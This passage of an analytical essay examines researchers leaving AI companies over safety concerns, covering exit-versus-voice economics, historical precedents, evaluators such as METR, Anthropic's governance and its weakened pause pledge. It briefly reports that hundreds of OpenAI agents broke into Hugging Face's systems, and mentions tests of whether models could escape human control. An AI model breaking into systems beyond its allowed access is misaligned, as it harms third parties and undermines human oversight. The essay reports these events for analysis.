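The earlier example shows why if we change what its numbers measure. The manager thought the best strategy was 10 and had moved the firm from 4 to 5.5, which left a loss of 4.5², or 20.25, by her estimate. Once she leaves, her colleagues choose 4 and the loss rises to 6², or 36. A founder can ignore that increase because it falls on the old firm's owners. But if the numbers measure danger to the public, she has added 15.75 to that danger by resigning, and she has also made a personal sacrifice. The public is better off only if she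 then reduces the danger by more than 15.75 from outside.

If she had no influence, the firm would choose 4 whether she stayed or left, so her departure would do no damage. Worried people with little influence should therefore leave more readily than those managers listen to. They should also go where they can still affect the company, by testing its models, helping to write laws or informing the public, because a quiet move to an unrelated job would achieve almost nothing.

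This is the best reason to treat safety-motivated departures as a separate kind, but the distinction is not perfectly clear. Anthropic's founders also hoped to change OpenAI from outside, by setting an example. But Anthropic could prosper even if OpenAI never changed, whereas an evaluator that changes nothing has failed.

People may also resign because they refuse to take part in something they think is wrong, whether or not resigning changes anything. That is a good reason to leave, but it means we can't assume everyone who resigned over safety had a plan for making the company safer.

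### Precedents at General Electric and Xerox PARC

The nuclear industry provides a much closer precedent than Fairchild. On 2 February 1976, three engineers in General Electric's nuclear division in California, Dale Bridenbaugh, Richard Hubbard and Gregory Minor, resigned together because they had come to believe that nuclear power was too dangerous. Bridenbaugh had managed a review of one of the company's designs for the containment, the structure meant to hold in radioactive material after an accident. He thought some plants should shut down until engineers knew whether the containment was strong enough.

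The three testified to Congress that month and supported a California ballot measure that would have restricted nuclear plants. Voters rejected the measure in June by about two to one. The engineers then set up a consultancy, MHB Technical Associates, which advised state governments and public interest groups on reactor safety.

Like the eight who left Shockley, the nuclear engineers took valuable technical knowledge with them, but they used it to scrutinize the industry instead of competing in it. The United States already licensed every reactor, and outside experts could testify at the licensing hearings. AI companies don't need a similar license to train a model, so researchers who leave them have had to help create institutions that might use their knowledge.

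Some computer scientists at Xerox PARC organized without resigning. In 1981 Severo Ornstein started an electronic mailing list there for colleagues worried about nuclear war. It grew into Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility, which argued during the 1980s that nobody could make software reliable enough to run a missile defense system. Its members could campaign and keep their jobs because they were criticizing the government's plans rather than Xerox's products.

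That is harder for someone complaining about her employer's main product, but some people are trying. NDTV Profit reported in August 2026 that Google DeepMind employees in London were trying to form a union, partly to make sure the company built its technology in line with their values.

### The nonprofits and who pays for them

Paul Christiano, who had led work on aligning language models at OpenAI, left in 2021 and founded the Alignment Research Center. He wanted to do more theoretical research, so his departure resembles other researchers' departures for academic freedom at least as much as it does a protest.

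Beth Barnes, who had also worked at OpenAI, joined him and built a team that tested AI models for dangerous abilities. In 2023 the team became a separate nonprofit, METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research). METR measures how long a task AI models can complete on their own and assesses whether they might escape human control. Donors fund its work. It does not charge AI companies for evaluations, although they have given it free access to models and computing credits.

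METR still depends on the companies for access. Anthropic agreed in 2026 to give METR's staff "employee-like access" to its offices, hardware and internal tools, according to *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal report reprinted by Hindustan Times. Anthropic's employees may share most information with METR's staff, but not the designs of Anthropic's models. OpenAI tried a similar arrangement with METR and another nonprofit, Redwood Research. METR said OpenAI had redacted some of the findings it could share.

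Miles Brundage, who had advised OpenAI on policy and on its readiness for very powerful AI, left in 2024 and later founded the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute. The institute focuses more on defining what a proper audit of an AI company would involve, and persuading people to demand one, than on carrying out audits itself. It had raised about $7.5 million when it opened in January 2026. Its donors include people who still work at frontier AI companies, which suggests that employees worried about safety can also stay in their jobs and fund outside efforts to check their employers.

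Sampura Research, the nonprofit that Rishub Jain helped start after leaving DeepMind, is building a system it calls a judge, which decides whether an AI model has behaved unsafely. An AI does most of the checking and asks a person when it is unsure. Jain and his co-founder, Joshua Jacob, plan to publish a ranking that compares their judge with people working alone and with AI working alone, and they accept that AI alone might do best. Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a policy research center, doubts that general tests of this sort are much use. She told NDTV Profit that nobody calls a drug safe in general, only for a particular illness, dose and type of patient.

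Jain's departure mostly fits the explanations that apply to neolabs. He had raised concerns about military uses of AI and joined the union drive, but he left to continue his research, and he had an offer of funding. He first asked the funder Coefficient Giving for a small grant to cover his expenses, and its staff encouraged him to submit a more ambitious proposal. It is now paying for the first 18 months. Philanthropists have thus made it easier for safety researchers to leave, much as investors have for the designers of well-known models, though with far smaller sums.

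### The reasons people gave in 2026

| Person | Company | When they left or said so | Main stated reason | What they did next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zoë Hitzig | OpenAI | February | Advertising in ChatGPT | Published a critical essay |
| Mrinank Sharma | Anthropic | February | Difficulty of letting values govern actions | Planned to study poetry |
| Alex Turner | Google DeepMind | June | Contract with the Pentagon | Independent research |
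| Joe Benton | Anthropic | August | Need for outside checks on AI companies | Arranged to join METR |
| Shaya Zarkesh | Anthropic | August | Doubt that Anthropic makes the world better | Published a letter to former colleagues |
| Jacob Coxon | Anthropic | September | Race to build superintelligence | Campaigned in public |
| David Robinson | OpenAI | October | Too little care between launches | Published a critical essay |

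A turn to products best explains Hitzig's resignation. She and Sharma left within about a week of each other in February for reasons that had little in common, though *AI safety shake-up* (Barrett, 2026) presented the coincidence as a sign of trouble at both companies. Hitzig, an economist, objected when OpenAI began to test advertisements in ChatGPT. She worried that a company dependent on advertising would be tempted to influence people using what they had told the chatbot about their illnesses, relationships and beliefs, but she did not think advertising was wrong in itself. OpenAI said that advertisements would not affect ChatGPT's answers and that it would not show users' conversations to advertisers.

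Robinson's complaint also involved products, but he cared more about how OpenAI worked. He had led transparency work on its safety team. In three and a half years there, he wrote the safety reports for 12 launches, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits*. In an essay for The Atlantic, he argued that OpenAI had succeeded by trial and error, which becomes too dangerous as AI grows more capable. He wanted AI companies to copy nuclear power plants, which plan slowly and keep several layers of backup so that one person's mistake cannot cause a disaster. "AI companies don't know how – but other people do," he wrote (quoted in Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*).

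The three General Electric engineers might have found that comparison surprising, since they left the nuclear industry because they thought it was not careful enough, three years before the serious accident at Three Mile Island. The example may still support Robinson's argument, because it suggests that an industry can learn to be more careful, but a regulator and a frightening accident pushed the nuclear industry to do so.

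OpenAI replied that it was tightening security in its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers and improving its monitoring of models while they run. It also said it was making sure its models did not become more capable than it could safely manage.

#### Alex Turner and the Pentagon contract

Turner left Google DeepMind more because of its customers than its products. According to DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis, the agreement under which Google bought the company in 2014 ruled out military use of its technology. In February 2025 Google removed a ban on weapons and some kinds of surveillance from its published principles. The following year the Pentagon pressed AI companies to allow "all lawful use" of their models. Anthropic refused, and the government labeled it a supply chain risk. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI, xAI and several other companies accepted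 terms similar to those Google eventually signed.

Turner spent months trying to prevent this from inside. In *Why I left Google DeepMind* (2026), he recalls deciding that Google would not care if 100 ordinary research engineers resigned, but might care about losing ten people who were hard to replace. He then thought Jeff Dean alone might be enough. Dean, Google's chief scientist, had pledged in 2018 not to support lethal autonomous weapons. About 250 colleagues signed a petition to Dean. Turner had lunch with him and wanted him to threaten to leave. Turner also sent Hassabis a 25-page proposal with contract language that Google could offer instead. Hassabis passed it to senior policy staff, who never gave Turner an answer.

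Turner learned from a group chat at 11:45 one night that Google had signed the Pentagon deal, and he left on 9 June. In *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit*, he wrote that he left because he could not do any more work. He was unemployed when he wrote it and had not joined another AI company.

His campaign fits the argument about influence quite well. He tried to use his influence, found he had none on the issue he cared about most, and left when staying no longer seemed to achieve anything. He scorns colleagues who say they stay to steer the company, and asks when their influence would ever produce a binding restriction if it could not produce one in this case.

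Hassabis has defended the opposite view. He told his biographer that he had chosen to build trust with Google's leaders so that he would be part of the discussion when a safety question arose. Turner admits that Hassabis may have prevented something worse. Nobody outside the negotiations can check this, which is a weakness of the argument for staying, because outsiders may be unable to tell whether an insider has achieved anything.

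Google says it still opposes using AI for domestic mass surveillance or in autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, NDTV reported. Turner answers that these commitments do not bind the government. He said at the time, in remarks quoted by Fortune, that Google had acknowledged it could not veto how the government used its models.

Most of the spin-outs in Klepper and Thompson's histories began with someone who had a new plan, whereas Turner wanted Google to keep a promise it had already made. In that respect he resembles the engineers who left Shockley to finish the transistor, but he could not fulfill Google's promise by starting his own company.

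#### Three departures from Anthropic

Coxon, Benton and Zarkesh left Anthropic within a few weeks of one another, and all three were troubled by competition between AI companies. None of them thought their colleagues were indifferent to the danger. Coxon wrote that OpenAI's staff had not deeply taken in what was at stake. He said Anthropic's staff had, but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they trusted no rival to be as responsible (Nolan). He wants Anthropic to refuse to work on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems with little human help.

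Anthropic and OpenAI did not immediately answer the Associated Press's questions about his resignation. Executives at both companies have argued that safety and capability do not really conflict, because more powerful models seem better at doing what users intend most of the time. They concede that the consequences can be worse when a more powerful model does something users did not intend.

Benton worked on Anthropic's safety team, so a lack of safety research at the company is unlikely to explain why he left. In Benton (2026), *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, he argues that every frontier company underinvests in safety because falling behind would do it too much harm. He thinks the companies could slow down together, but that they lack political support and might break antitrust law by agreeing to it. In his view, voters and politicians are unlikely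 to help while nobody outside the companies can see what is happening. He writes that an AI company could lose control of its systems without the public ever knowing.

He therefore chose to join METR. Of all the departures in 2026, his best matches the theory that worried researchers leave to influence their former employers from outside. More safety research at Anthropic would not have solved the problem he describes, because people have no reason to trust a company's report on itself, however good its staff. His former manager there, Evan Hubinger, shares many of his fears but stayed, perhaps because he had more influence to lose.

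Zarkesh joined Anthropic in October 2024. In a letter of November 2026, he argues that people who believe Anthropic is more responsible than its rivals have an unselfish reason to keep it ahead, which makes compromises easier to justify. They also have a reason to think badly of the rivals, because the case for racing is weaker if the rivals are trustworthy. He says he did not realize how much this had affected his own reasoning until he left.

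A clearer view is another possible gain from leaving. But he spent the following months talking to employees of other laboratories, people in AI safety and journalists, who have their own biases, so he may have partly exchanged one set of influences for another. He also credits Anthropic with letting in outside evaluators, delaying its next large training run and moving many researchers to safety work.

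Zarkesh also has a practical worry: the companies will need to trust one another to slow down together. He praises OpenAI for publishing figures on how well its models predict text. Laboratories usually guard such figures closely, and publishing them might help to set a common pace. He admits that OpenAI may favor this measure because it suits the company. Dario Amodei's distrust of OpenAI's leaders helped to create Anthropic, and Zarkesh now thinks the same distrust may hinder an agreement.

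### What the departures have changed so far

Coxon's posts about his resignation reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to Huamani (2026), in *‘Gambling with our lives’*, and Senator Bernie Sanders said he would soon introduce a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence. Within days Amodei called for the industry to slow down, and Sam Altman agreed.

Coxon's effect is much harder to determine. *Anthropic Researcher's Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes how attention surged after his post and how the chief executives' own statements then increased it. The public had also just learned that hundreds of OpenAI's agents, AI programs that carry out tasks on their own, had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In July, more than a thousand employees had signed the letter about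 slowing down. Without those events, a farewell from a researcher who had been at Anthropic for four months might have attracted very little notice.

OpenAI had asked METR to investigate the break-in, and Coxon said the report shocked him, according to Hindustan Times. He resigned days later. Barnes had left OpenAI years earlier, and evidence from METR, which she founded, had now influenced someone still inside a frontier company. Leaving is supposed to work roughly this way for someone who worries about harm to others, though it took years and OpenAI had to agree to the investigation.

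Turner's campaign failed by its own standard, because Google signed the contract. Dean left Google in August, and Turner added a note to his essay praising him for honoring his pledge. Turner acknowledged that no public information connects the departure with the Pentagon. Alphabet also helped fund Dean's new company, which makes it seem unlikely that he left in protest.

Researchers who leave a company can speak more freely, but they may not do so. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, left Google in 2023 so he could speak about the dangers of AI without considering the company's interests. Turner complains that Hinton and other famous researchers had called for limits on autonomous weapons but stayed silent when the Pentagon pressured Anthropic.

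In *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, the podcast host Rob Wiblin argues that criticism works because companies fear that their employees will decide they are working for the wrong side and that hiring will become harder. His example is a draft federal law that Anthropic circulated privately in 2026. The draft would have let the government halt a model's training only if the Commerce Secretary persuaded a single federal court that the danger was imminent, and it would have overridden many state laws. After fierce criticism online, Anthropic said it would rewrite the part on state laws. Wiblin thought the changes did not go far enough, because states would still be unable to stop a dangerous model.

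That case supports Wiblin's general point, but it does not show that anyone needs to resign. People who had never worked at Anthropic could criticize the draft, and Wiblin urged the company's current employees to object from inside. A resignation probably adds the most when outsiders doubt that insiders mean what they say. Some skeptics, for example, regard talk of extinction as advertising for powerful products.

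Money can weaken that effect. At a talk in November, Coxon called the OpenAI shares he had kept "blood money" and added that he liked money. After people ridiculed him online, he promised to give the shares' full value to AI safety organizations, according to The Standard's *'Insane' to see AI in hands of private giants* (2026). He told AFP that he would ideally do safety research at a nonprofit, but he thought there was no longer enough time for it and that only political action would slow the companies down.

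Political action has been slow as well. President Trump rejected a slowdown, saying that American laboratories must stay ahead of China. Turner told NDTV that even if OpenAI and Anthropic stopped, another company would soon take their place, so he now hopes for an agreement between the United States and China. Anthropic's employees use the same fear of less careful rivals to justify staying. Because of such rivals, stopping one company would not be enough, but that doesn't settle whether a particular person does more good inside a company or outside it.

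### What employees may say, and to whom

Researchers who leave to inform the public can do little if they aren't allowed to speak. In May 2024 the public learned that OpenAI had asked departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticize the company, and that those who refused could lose shares that had already vested. The agreement also barred signers from mentioning that it existed. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left that spring, refused to sign although the shares made up most of his family's wealth. Altman said he was embarrassed by the terms and that OpenAI had never actually taken back anyone's vested shares. The company dropped the terms and released most former employees from them.

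A researcher who left OpenAI before May 2024 and said nothing critical may have had no complaint, or may have signed an agreement not to criticize the company. We should therefore be careful about treating silence in those years as a sign of a friendly departure.

Employees who stay take risks too. In October 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. They had been urging companies not to adopt AI designs that hide more of a model's reasoning. Today's models write out intermediate steps, which people can read for signs of bad behavior. Balesni had shared a proposal on this with Ryan Greenblatt, then at Redwood Research, after removing company secrets from it. Balesni says he had permission to speak to Greenblatt.

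OpenAI was looking for the source of a leak about its models' designs. Its security staff examined the researchers' phones and found that some had used disappearing messages with Greenblatt, who denies leaking anything. Korbak said OpenAI told him he had dealt with a third party through unsanctioned channels. Wang said the company's reason in her case was that she had repeatedly opened an executive's email, but OpenAI told the Journal that the access itself was not the problem.

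According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), OpenAI said it dismissed the three for breaking clear policies on sensitive information, not for raising safety concerns, and that its work required "a high degree of trust". Balesni believes they lost their jobs for putting safety ahead of the company's short-term interests. OpenAI has not published enough to show who is right. A company has good reason to keep its designs secret, but Korbak says his former colleagues are now afraid to talk to outside groups. If he is right, that is a loss even if the firings were justified.

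A 2025 California law, SB 53, bars frontier AI developers from punishing certain employees for reporting a specific and substantial danger to public safety from a catastrophic risk. The law defines this as a risk that could contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The largest developers must also let employees report dangers anonymously and give them monthly updates on their reports.

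The protection covers reports to the state's attorney general, federal authorities and people inside the company with the power to investigate, but not reports to journalists or evaluators such as METR. It applies only to employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents. Benton might well have qualified while on Anthropic's safety team, but Coxon, who worked on training models, probably would not have.

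## Whether the new organizations keep their founding purpose

Anthropic's founders left OpenAI partly because they did not trust its leaders to put safety first. Less than six years later, Jacob Coxon and others resigned from Anthropic because they were troubled by the AI race it had joined.

People who worry about AI draw opposite conclusions from this. Leaving can be a remedy if the new company keeps to its purpose, but if it gives way to the same pressures as its parent, each departure repeats the problem and adds another company. People in the semiconductor industry never had to settle the question, because the public was hardly worse off when Fairchild lost its founders, much as Shockley had.

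### Anthropic's revenue and stock-market listing

Anthropic is now under far more commercial pressure than OpenAI was when Anthropic's founders left it. Anthropic's revenue rose from $41 million in 2023 to about $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026 (Grandhi, 2026, *Anthropic IPO puts mission-first capitalism to the test*). It took in another $16.8 billion between July and September, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter (2026, *Anthropic Files Its S-1*).

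On 18 November 2026 Anthropic announced a price of $83 a share for its Nasdaq listing. WKNO's *AI giant Anthropic raises more than $100 billion in record-setting IPO* (2026) put the total raised at more than $107 billion, a record, and the company's value at around $1.5 trillion. The total appears to include $26 billion in shares for companies such as Google, Nvidia and Microsoft, OpenAI's early backer. It also appears to include about $1.9 billion that the seven founders received for some of their own shares.

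By December, Anthropic had to satisfy public shareholders as well as customers. Pressure from customers may be harder to resist, because many have no long-term contract and can leave when a competitor's model improves. More than 80% of the company's revenue from July to September came from models it had released in the previous six months.

Anthropic has also promised to pay for computing power. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* puts the commitments at at least $417 billion, which the company must pay however well its business does. Mowshowitz's figure is about $800 billion, probably because he includes contracts that Anthropic has planned or could still cancel.

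Anthropic held $132 billion in cash and short-term investments even before the listing, so it could probably afford to stop releasing models for a few months. A long pause while its competitors continued would be much more dangerous for the company.

### Who controls Anthropic

Anthropic is a Delaware public benefit corporation. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) says that directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people affected by the company's conduct, and the company's stated purpose of developing advanced AI responsibly "for the long-term benefit of humanity". OpenAI has had the same legal form since 2025, so the form alone gives little reason to expect Anthropic to be more careful than OpenAI. Anthropic acknowledged in *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* that the law lets directors weigh the public's interests but does not make them answerable to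 the public.

Anthropic set up the trust to fill that gap. The trustees have no financial stake in the company and choose their own successors. They hold a special class of shares that lets them elect and remove a majority of the directors. The seven founders together hold another special share, which carries 50.1% of the votes on most other matters, including the election of the remaining directors. Someone who bought shares in November therefore got a stake in the company's future profits but very little say in its decisions.

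NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out that the trustees cannot dismiss Dario Amodei themselves. They would have to work through the directors. Anthropic designed a "failsafe" that lets a large enough majority of shareholders change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent. An early critique, *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, concluded that Anthropic had not shown that the trust could do anything shareholders disliked. Mowshowitz, who read the listing documents, thinks the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

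Jesse Fried, a Harvard law professor, thinks investors' power to remove Anthropic's trustees makes the company's arrangement workable. He and Idan Reiter studied the only three businesses that have given guardians of a mission power over investors, Gioino (2026) reported in *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*. At the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's, independent directors tried in 2021 to end sales through an Israeli licensee. Unilever, the owner, overrode them and gave the licensee permanent rights. At OpenAI, the board dismissed Sam Altman in 2023, but he returned and the directors who had worried about safety lost their seats. Fried expects Anthropic's trustees to push less hard than those directors did, because investors could remove them if they went too far.

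That argument is good for a trust that influences a company gradually over many years, but poor for one that may have to stop the company in an emergency, when shareholders would have the most to lose and the most reason to use the failsafe.

The trustees have also changed. The first five included Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who had left OpenAI in 2021. Before the listing, the business ethics professor Ewan Kingston counted only three trustees, Richard Fontaine, the economist Ben Bernanke and Neil Buddy Shah, who works in global health. Kingston thought they might represent concerns about foreign policy and economic disruption well, but concerns about losing control of AI less well. According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, the board's safety and risk committee had two members, one who runs the drug company Novartis and one who worked in the Trump White House. Neither is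 an AI researcher, though a drug company executive knows something about testing products before release.

These arrangements protect Anthropic's purpose mainly from its investors, and much less from its founders if they decide that competition leaves them no choice. Anthropic weakened its best-known safety promise in February 2026, nine months before the listing, so public shareholders cannot have been the cause.

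### The pledge to pause

In September 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of if-then commitments. For example, if a model became capable of helping someone make a biological weapon, the company would have to introduce stricter safeguards. If it could not do so in time, it would pause. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary by Williams and Freund for the research organization GovAI, describes how the commitment changed.

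| Version | What Anthropic would do if its safeguards fell behind | When it might do less |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Pause | In an extreme emergency, such as a reckless bad actor about to cause a catastrophe |
| October 2024 | Pause | If a competitor reached the same danger level, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards |
| February 2026 | Keep its current safeguards, with no general promise to pause | It would add some stronger safeguards only if competitors did too, or if it had a clear lead |

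Anthropic (2026) explained that it had found it very hard to tell whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing them did not prove that the risk was high. It had also hoped that governments would act as AI became more capable, but they had moved slowly. Some of the safeguards might be impossible for one company to achieve. For example, the research institute RAND considers full protection against the most capable state hackers "currently not possible".

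Competition was the other reason Anthropic eased its safety restrictions. An executive quoted in Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* saw no sense in making unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic argues that if it stopped alone, less careful companies would take the lead and it would lose its ability to do safety research.

In place of the pledge, Anthropic promised to publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months, along with a list of safety goals that it does not guarantee it will meet. It also said it would try to match any competitor's better safeguards if the cost was similar.

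According to Mowshowitz in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, many outsiders thought Anthropic had broken its word. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, answered in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic could always revise the policy and had warned that it might do so if other developers did not make similar commitments. That is true, but some employees had described the policy differently. In a comment on Karnofsky's piece, one reader recalled employees saying in almost every conversation that the policy was an explicit commitment and that he should hold Anthropic to it.

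Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but became more positive. They thought Anthropic's alternatives were to keep the pledge and fall behind, or to keep it and use the exception, which would have tempted the company to understate how much danger it was adding. They preferred that it drop the pledge openly. They still believe the change makes Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks, and they note that the company largely judges its own progress.

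Anthropic's defense of the rewrite is reasonable, but in making it the company concedes a good deal to the people who left. Joe Benton argued that no frontier company can accept falling behind for the sake of safety, and Anthropic gave much the same reason for dropping the pledge.

The rewrite also changed the rules on using AI to do AI research. Under the old policy, once a model could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic, the company had to explain how it had reduced the risks to an acceptable level. The new policy drops that threshold and keeps a higher one, for a model that could compress two years of AI progress into one. By October, Anthropic's core business plan was to use AI to build better AI, and it expected to lose to its rivals otherwise, according to Mowshowitz's reading of the listing documents. Removing a requirement on work the company was coming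 to depend on is what we would expect if commercial pressure were shaping the policy, though Anthropic may have had good technical reasons to redraw the threshold.

### What Anthropic has given up for safety

Anthropic has also made decisions that a company interested only in growth would probably have avoided. In the summer of 2026 it halted outside cybersecurity tests of its models. It also paused some of its riskier training environments, simulated settings where a model learns by trial and error, for several weeks. Shaya Zarkesh, who had resigned by then, credited the company with delaying its next large training run. Earlier in the year it had refused the Pentagon's terms.

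In August, Anthropic cut off customers who had violated its policies. It estimated that they had provided 5–7% of its revenue from January to September, or roughly $2 billion. This evidence is more ambiguous, because Anthropic had been taking their money for months and the violations may have had little to do with catastrophic risk.

Anthropic seems to have remained among the leading AI companies despite these decisions. Its revenue grew by about 45% from the second quarter to the third. That was much slower than before, but Mowshowitz attributes the slowdown to stronger competition and customers' dissatisfaction with some of its models, not to its caution.

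In his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei called for the industry to slow down. He proposed that AI companies admit outside evaluators, coordinate the pace of their work and support international cooperation. Anthropic promised to admit evaluators regardless of what its rivals did. But it would not slow down alone, and Mowshowitz found the same position in the listing documents a month later.

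The proposal is consistent with the February policy. Anthropic accepts the burdens it can bear while staying competitive, and asks for collective action on the rest. Its leaders have been fairly open about this, which answers part of Amodei's earlier complaint about OpenAI's sincerity. But this approach also gives the least careful serious competitor a large influence on how careful Anthropic will be.

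### Whether a careful competitor speeds the race

Some critics think founding a safety-minded AI company makes the danger worse, even if its leaders are sincere, because another strong competitor gives the others a reason to release models sooner and spend more on chips. David Hsu, a Wharton School professor, made a related complaint in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, saying that Anthropic wanted investors to pay for "a race to more autonomous AI" even though it admitted that its safety work might not keep up.

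To test this charge, we would have to know what the other companies would have done without Anthropic. Those companies had other reasons to hurry. Anthropic launched Claude in early 2023, a few months after ChatGPT, so it did not start the rush to release chatbots. OpenAI's "code red" in December 2025 was a response to Google. OpenAI cut its prices in July 2026, and Anthropic followed with a smaller cut in September.

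Anthropic is now one of OpenAI's closest competitors, and has raised more in a stock-market listing than any other company. Critics who say it has sped up the AI race are probably right, since the rest of the industry is unlikely to have moved as fast without it. No one knows how large the effect is, which matters because a small one might be acceptable in exchange for better safety practices across the industry.

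Anthropic replies that effective safety research depends on building frontier models, and that commercial success helps pay for them. This argument is weaker now that METR's staff can study Anthropic's models from inside the company without building any themselves. But they can only do this because Anthropic built the models and let them in. OpenAI redacted some of what METR could share under a similar arrangement. So it may help to have at least one frontier company whose leaders want outsiders to examine it, but that is a narrower claim than saying safety researchers need to build the models.

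The other part of the reply is that a careful company among the leading developers sets standards that others adopt. Decent evidence supports this. OpenAI and Google DeepMind soon followed Anthropic in adopting safety frameworks, and Williams and Freund count 11 companies that have now done so. Some companies also adopted filters like Anthropic's to block help with biological weapons. California, New York and the European Union have begun to require developers to publish plans for managing catastrophic risks.

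Government pressure might have led the companies to do some of this anyway, but Williams and Freund say many modeled their frameworks on Anthropic's. It is harder to show that the frameworks made anyone safer. A company can publish a plan without delaying a model because of it, and a delay would be much better evidence for Anthropic's argument.

This kind of influence can also spread weaker standards. Williams and Freund worry that other companies will use the February rewrite as an excuse to reduce their own commitments without publishing more about their risks in return.

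Amodei's "race to the top" also assumes that careful companies do well enough for others to want to copy them. Yet Anthropic warned investors that its safety measures might make its models improve more slowly than those of less careful competitors, Yeni Şafak reported. Companies' disclosures to investors list nearly everything that might go wrong, so the warning is not a forecast. But if caution turns out to be a commercial disadvantage, competitors will have little reason to imitate it unless the law requires them to.

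### Safe Superintelligence and the evaluators

Ilya Sutskever's company, Safe Superintelligence, has avoided some of this pressure by selling nothing, so it has no revenue to protect and no customers who might leave for a better model. But it has taken billions of dollars from investors, some of whom were reportedly pressing for progress by August 2026. Fried and Reiter found that Sutskever had not set up guardians like Anthropic's trustees, so whether the company keeps its purpose depends mostly on him, his colleagues, and the terms the investors accepted.

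Safe Superintelligence is also much harder to judge because it works in secret. Outsiders could see Anthropic weaken its promise because Anthropic had published each version, but Safe Superintelligence could change its plans a great deal before anyone outside noticed. Its apparent consistency is therefore weak evidence that it has been more faithful to its purpose than Anthropic.

Evaluators such as METR do not build frontier models, so they avoid the criticism that they add another competitor. But they depend on donors and on the consent of the companies they examine. A company that dislikes one report can refuse to cooperate on the next. An evaluator might respond by asking easier questions or softening its conclusions, and outsiders would find this harder to detect than a new clause in a published policy.

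Donations can create a conflict too. People who work at frontier AI companies already help fund Miles Brundage's auditing institute. Anthropic's listing will eventually make it easier for its employees to sell shares and give money away, so some evaluators may come to depend on money made at the companies they are supposed to check. Christiano, who founded the research center that METR grew out of, was also one of Anthropic's first trustees.

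This does not seem to have made METR timid so far, judging by its report on the break-in by OpenAI's agents. But METR would have had much less to report if OpenAI had refused to cooperate.

### Drift and reasonable revision

A company can usually give sensible reasons for revising its rules, whether it is abandoning its purpose or learning from experience. The February rewrite therefore did little to settle the argument about Anthropic. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime critic of AI companies, felt it proved he had been right to call the policy empty. A reader of *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* asked where he had said so in advance. The question was fair, since critics can remember their predictions as better than they were.

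A longer record would help show whether Anthropic is drifting from its founding purpose. The changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists four more revisions between April and July 2026. If the company keeps loosening rules just before they would constrain it, and tightens them only when doing so requires little sacrifice, drift will be the better explanation. So far, it has widened the exception to its pledge and then dropped the pledge, but it has kept its existing safeguards. This mixed record fits a sincere company with limited options about as well as it fits one that is gradually abandoning its purpose.

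Anthropic's stated reason for the rewrite is that it cannot adopt the strictest safeguards alone, which suggests a better test. If its main competitors adopted them, or a law required everyone to, Anthropic should accept them promptly, even if that meant pausing. If it then found another reason to wait, competition would look more like an excuse. One slightly discouraging early sign is that the federal bill Anthropic drafted in 2026 would have made it hard for the government to stop a training run.

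The risk reports could provide another test if Anthropic concluded that a new model was too dangerous to release while a competitor was about to release a similar one. Holding the model back would be strong evidence that Anthropic still put its purpose first. A release would be harder to interpret, because the new policy allows the company to proceed if it explains why. Outsiders would also have to rely heavily on Anthropic's own account of the danger, since the policy requires independent review only in narrow circumstances.

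## What departures do to the laboratory left behind

The people who left OpenAI for Anthropic stopped arguing for caution inside OpenAI. If OpenAI became less careful without them, the public may have lost more by their departure than it gained from a new company with better intentions. Researchers who worry about AI disagree about this, and many of them face the question when deciding whether to resign.

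### Exit and voice

In *Exit, Voice and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman described two ways people can respond to a company, organization or country that has become unsatisfactory. They can leave, which he called exit, or speak up and try to improve it, which he called voice. Loyalty makes them more likely to stay and speak up.

Exit can discipline a company that loses money when its customers go, but it works badly when the organization hardly notices the loss. If a public school declines, for example, the parents who care most about education may move their children to private schools. The school keeps its public funding but loses the parents who would have complained most effectively. Hirschman thought something similar had happened to Nigeria's railways. In such cases, he wrote, the exit of "the most valuable members of an organization" fatally weakened voice.

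Safety researchers at an AI company are in a similar position to those parents. They bring in little revenue, so losing them does the company little commercial harm, and they are the employees most likely to object to a risky release.

One departure can also lead to another. Suppose ten managers have an equal say in how cautious their company is. Five want a caution level of 10 and five want 4, so the company settles on the average, 7. As in Klepper and Thompson's model, a manager who wants 10 stays as long as the squared difference between her preferred level and the company's, here (10 − 7)² = 9, is below her cost of leaving, say 15.

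| Worried managers still there | Company's choice | Squared difference from 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 7.0 | 9.0 |
| 4 | 6.7 | 11.1 |
| 3 | 6.3 | 14.1 |
| 2 | 5.7 | 18.4 |
| 1 | 5.0 | 25.0 |
| 0 | 4.0 | 36.0 |

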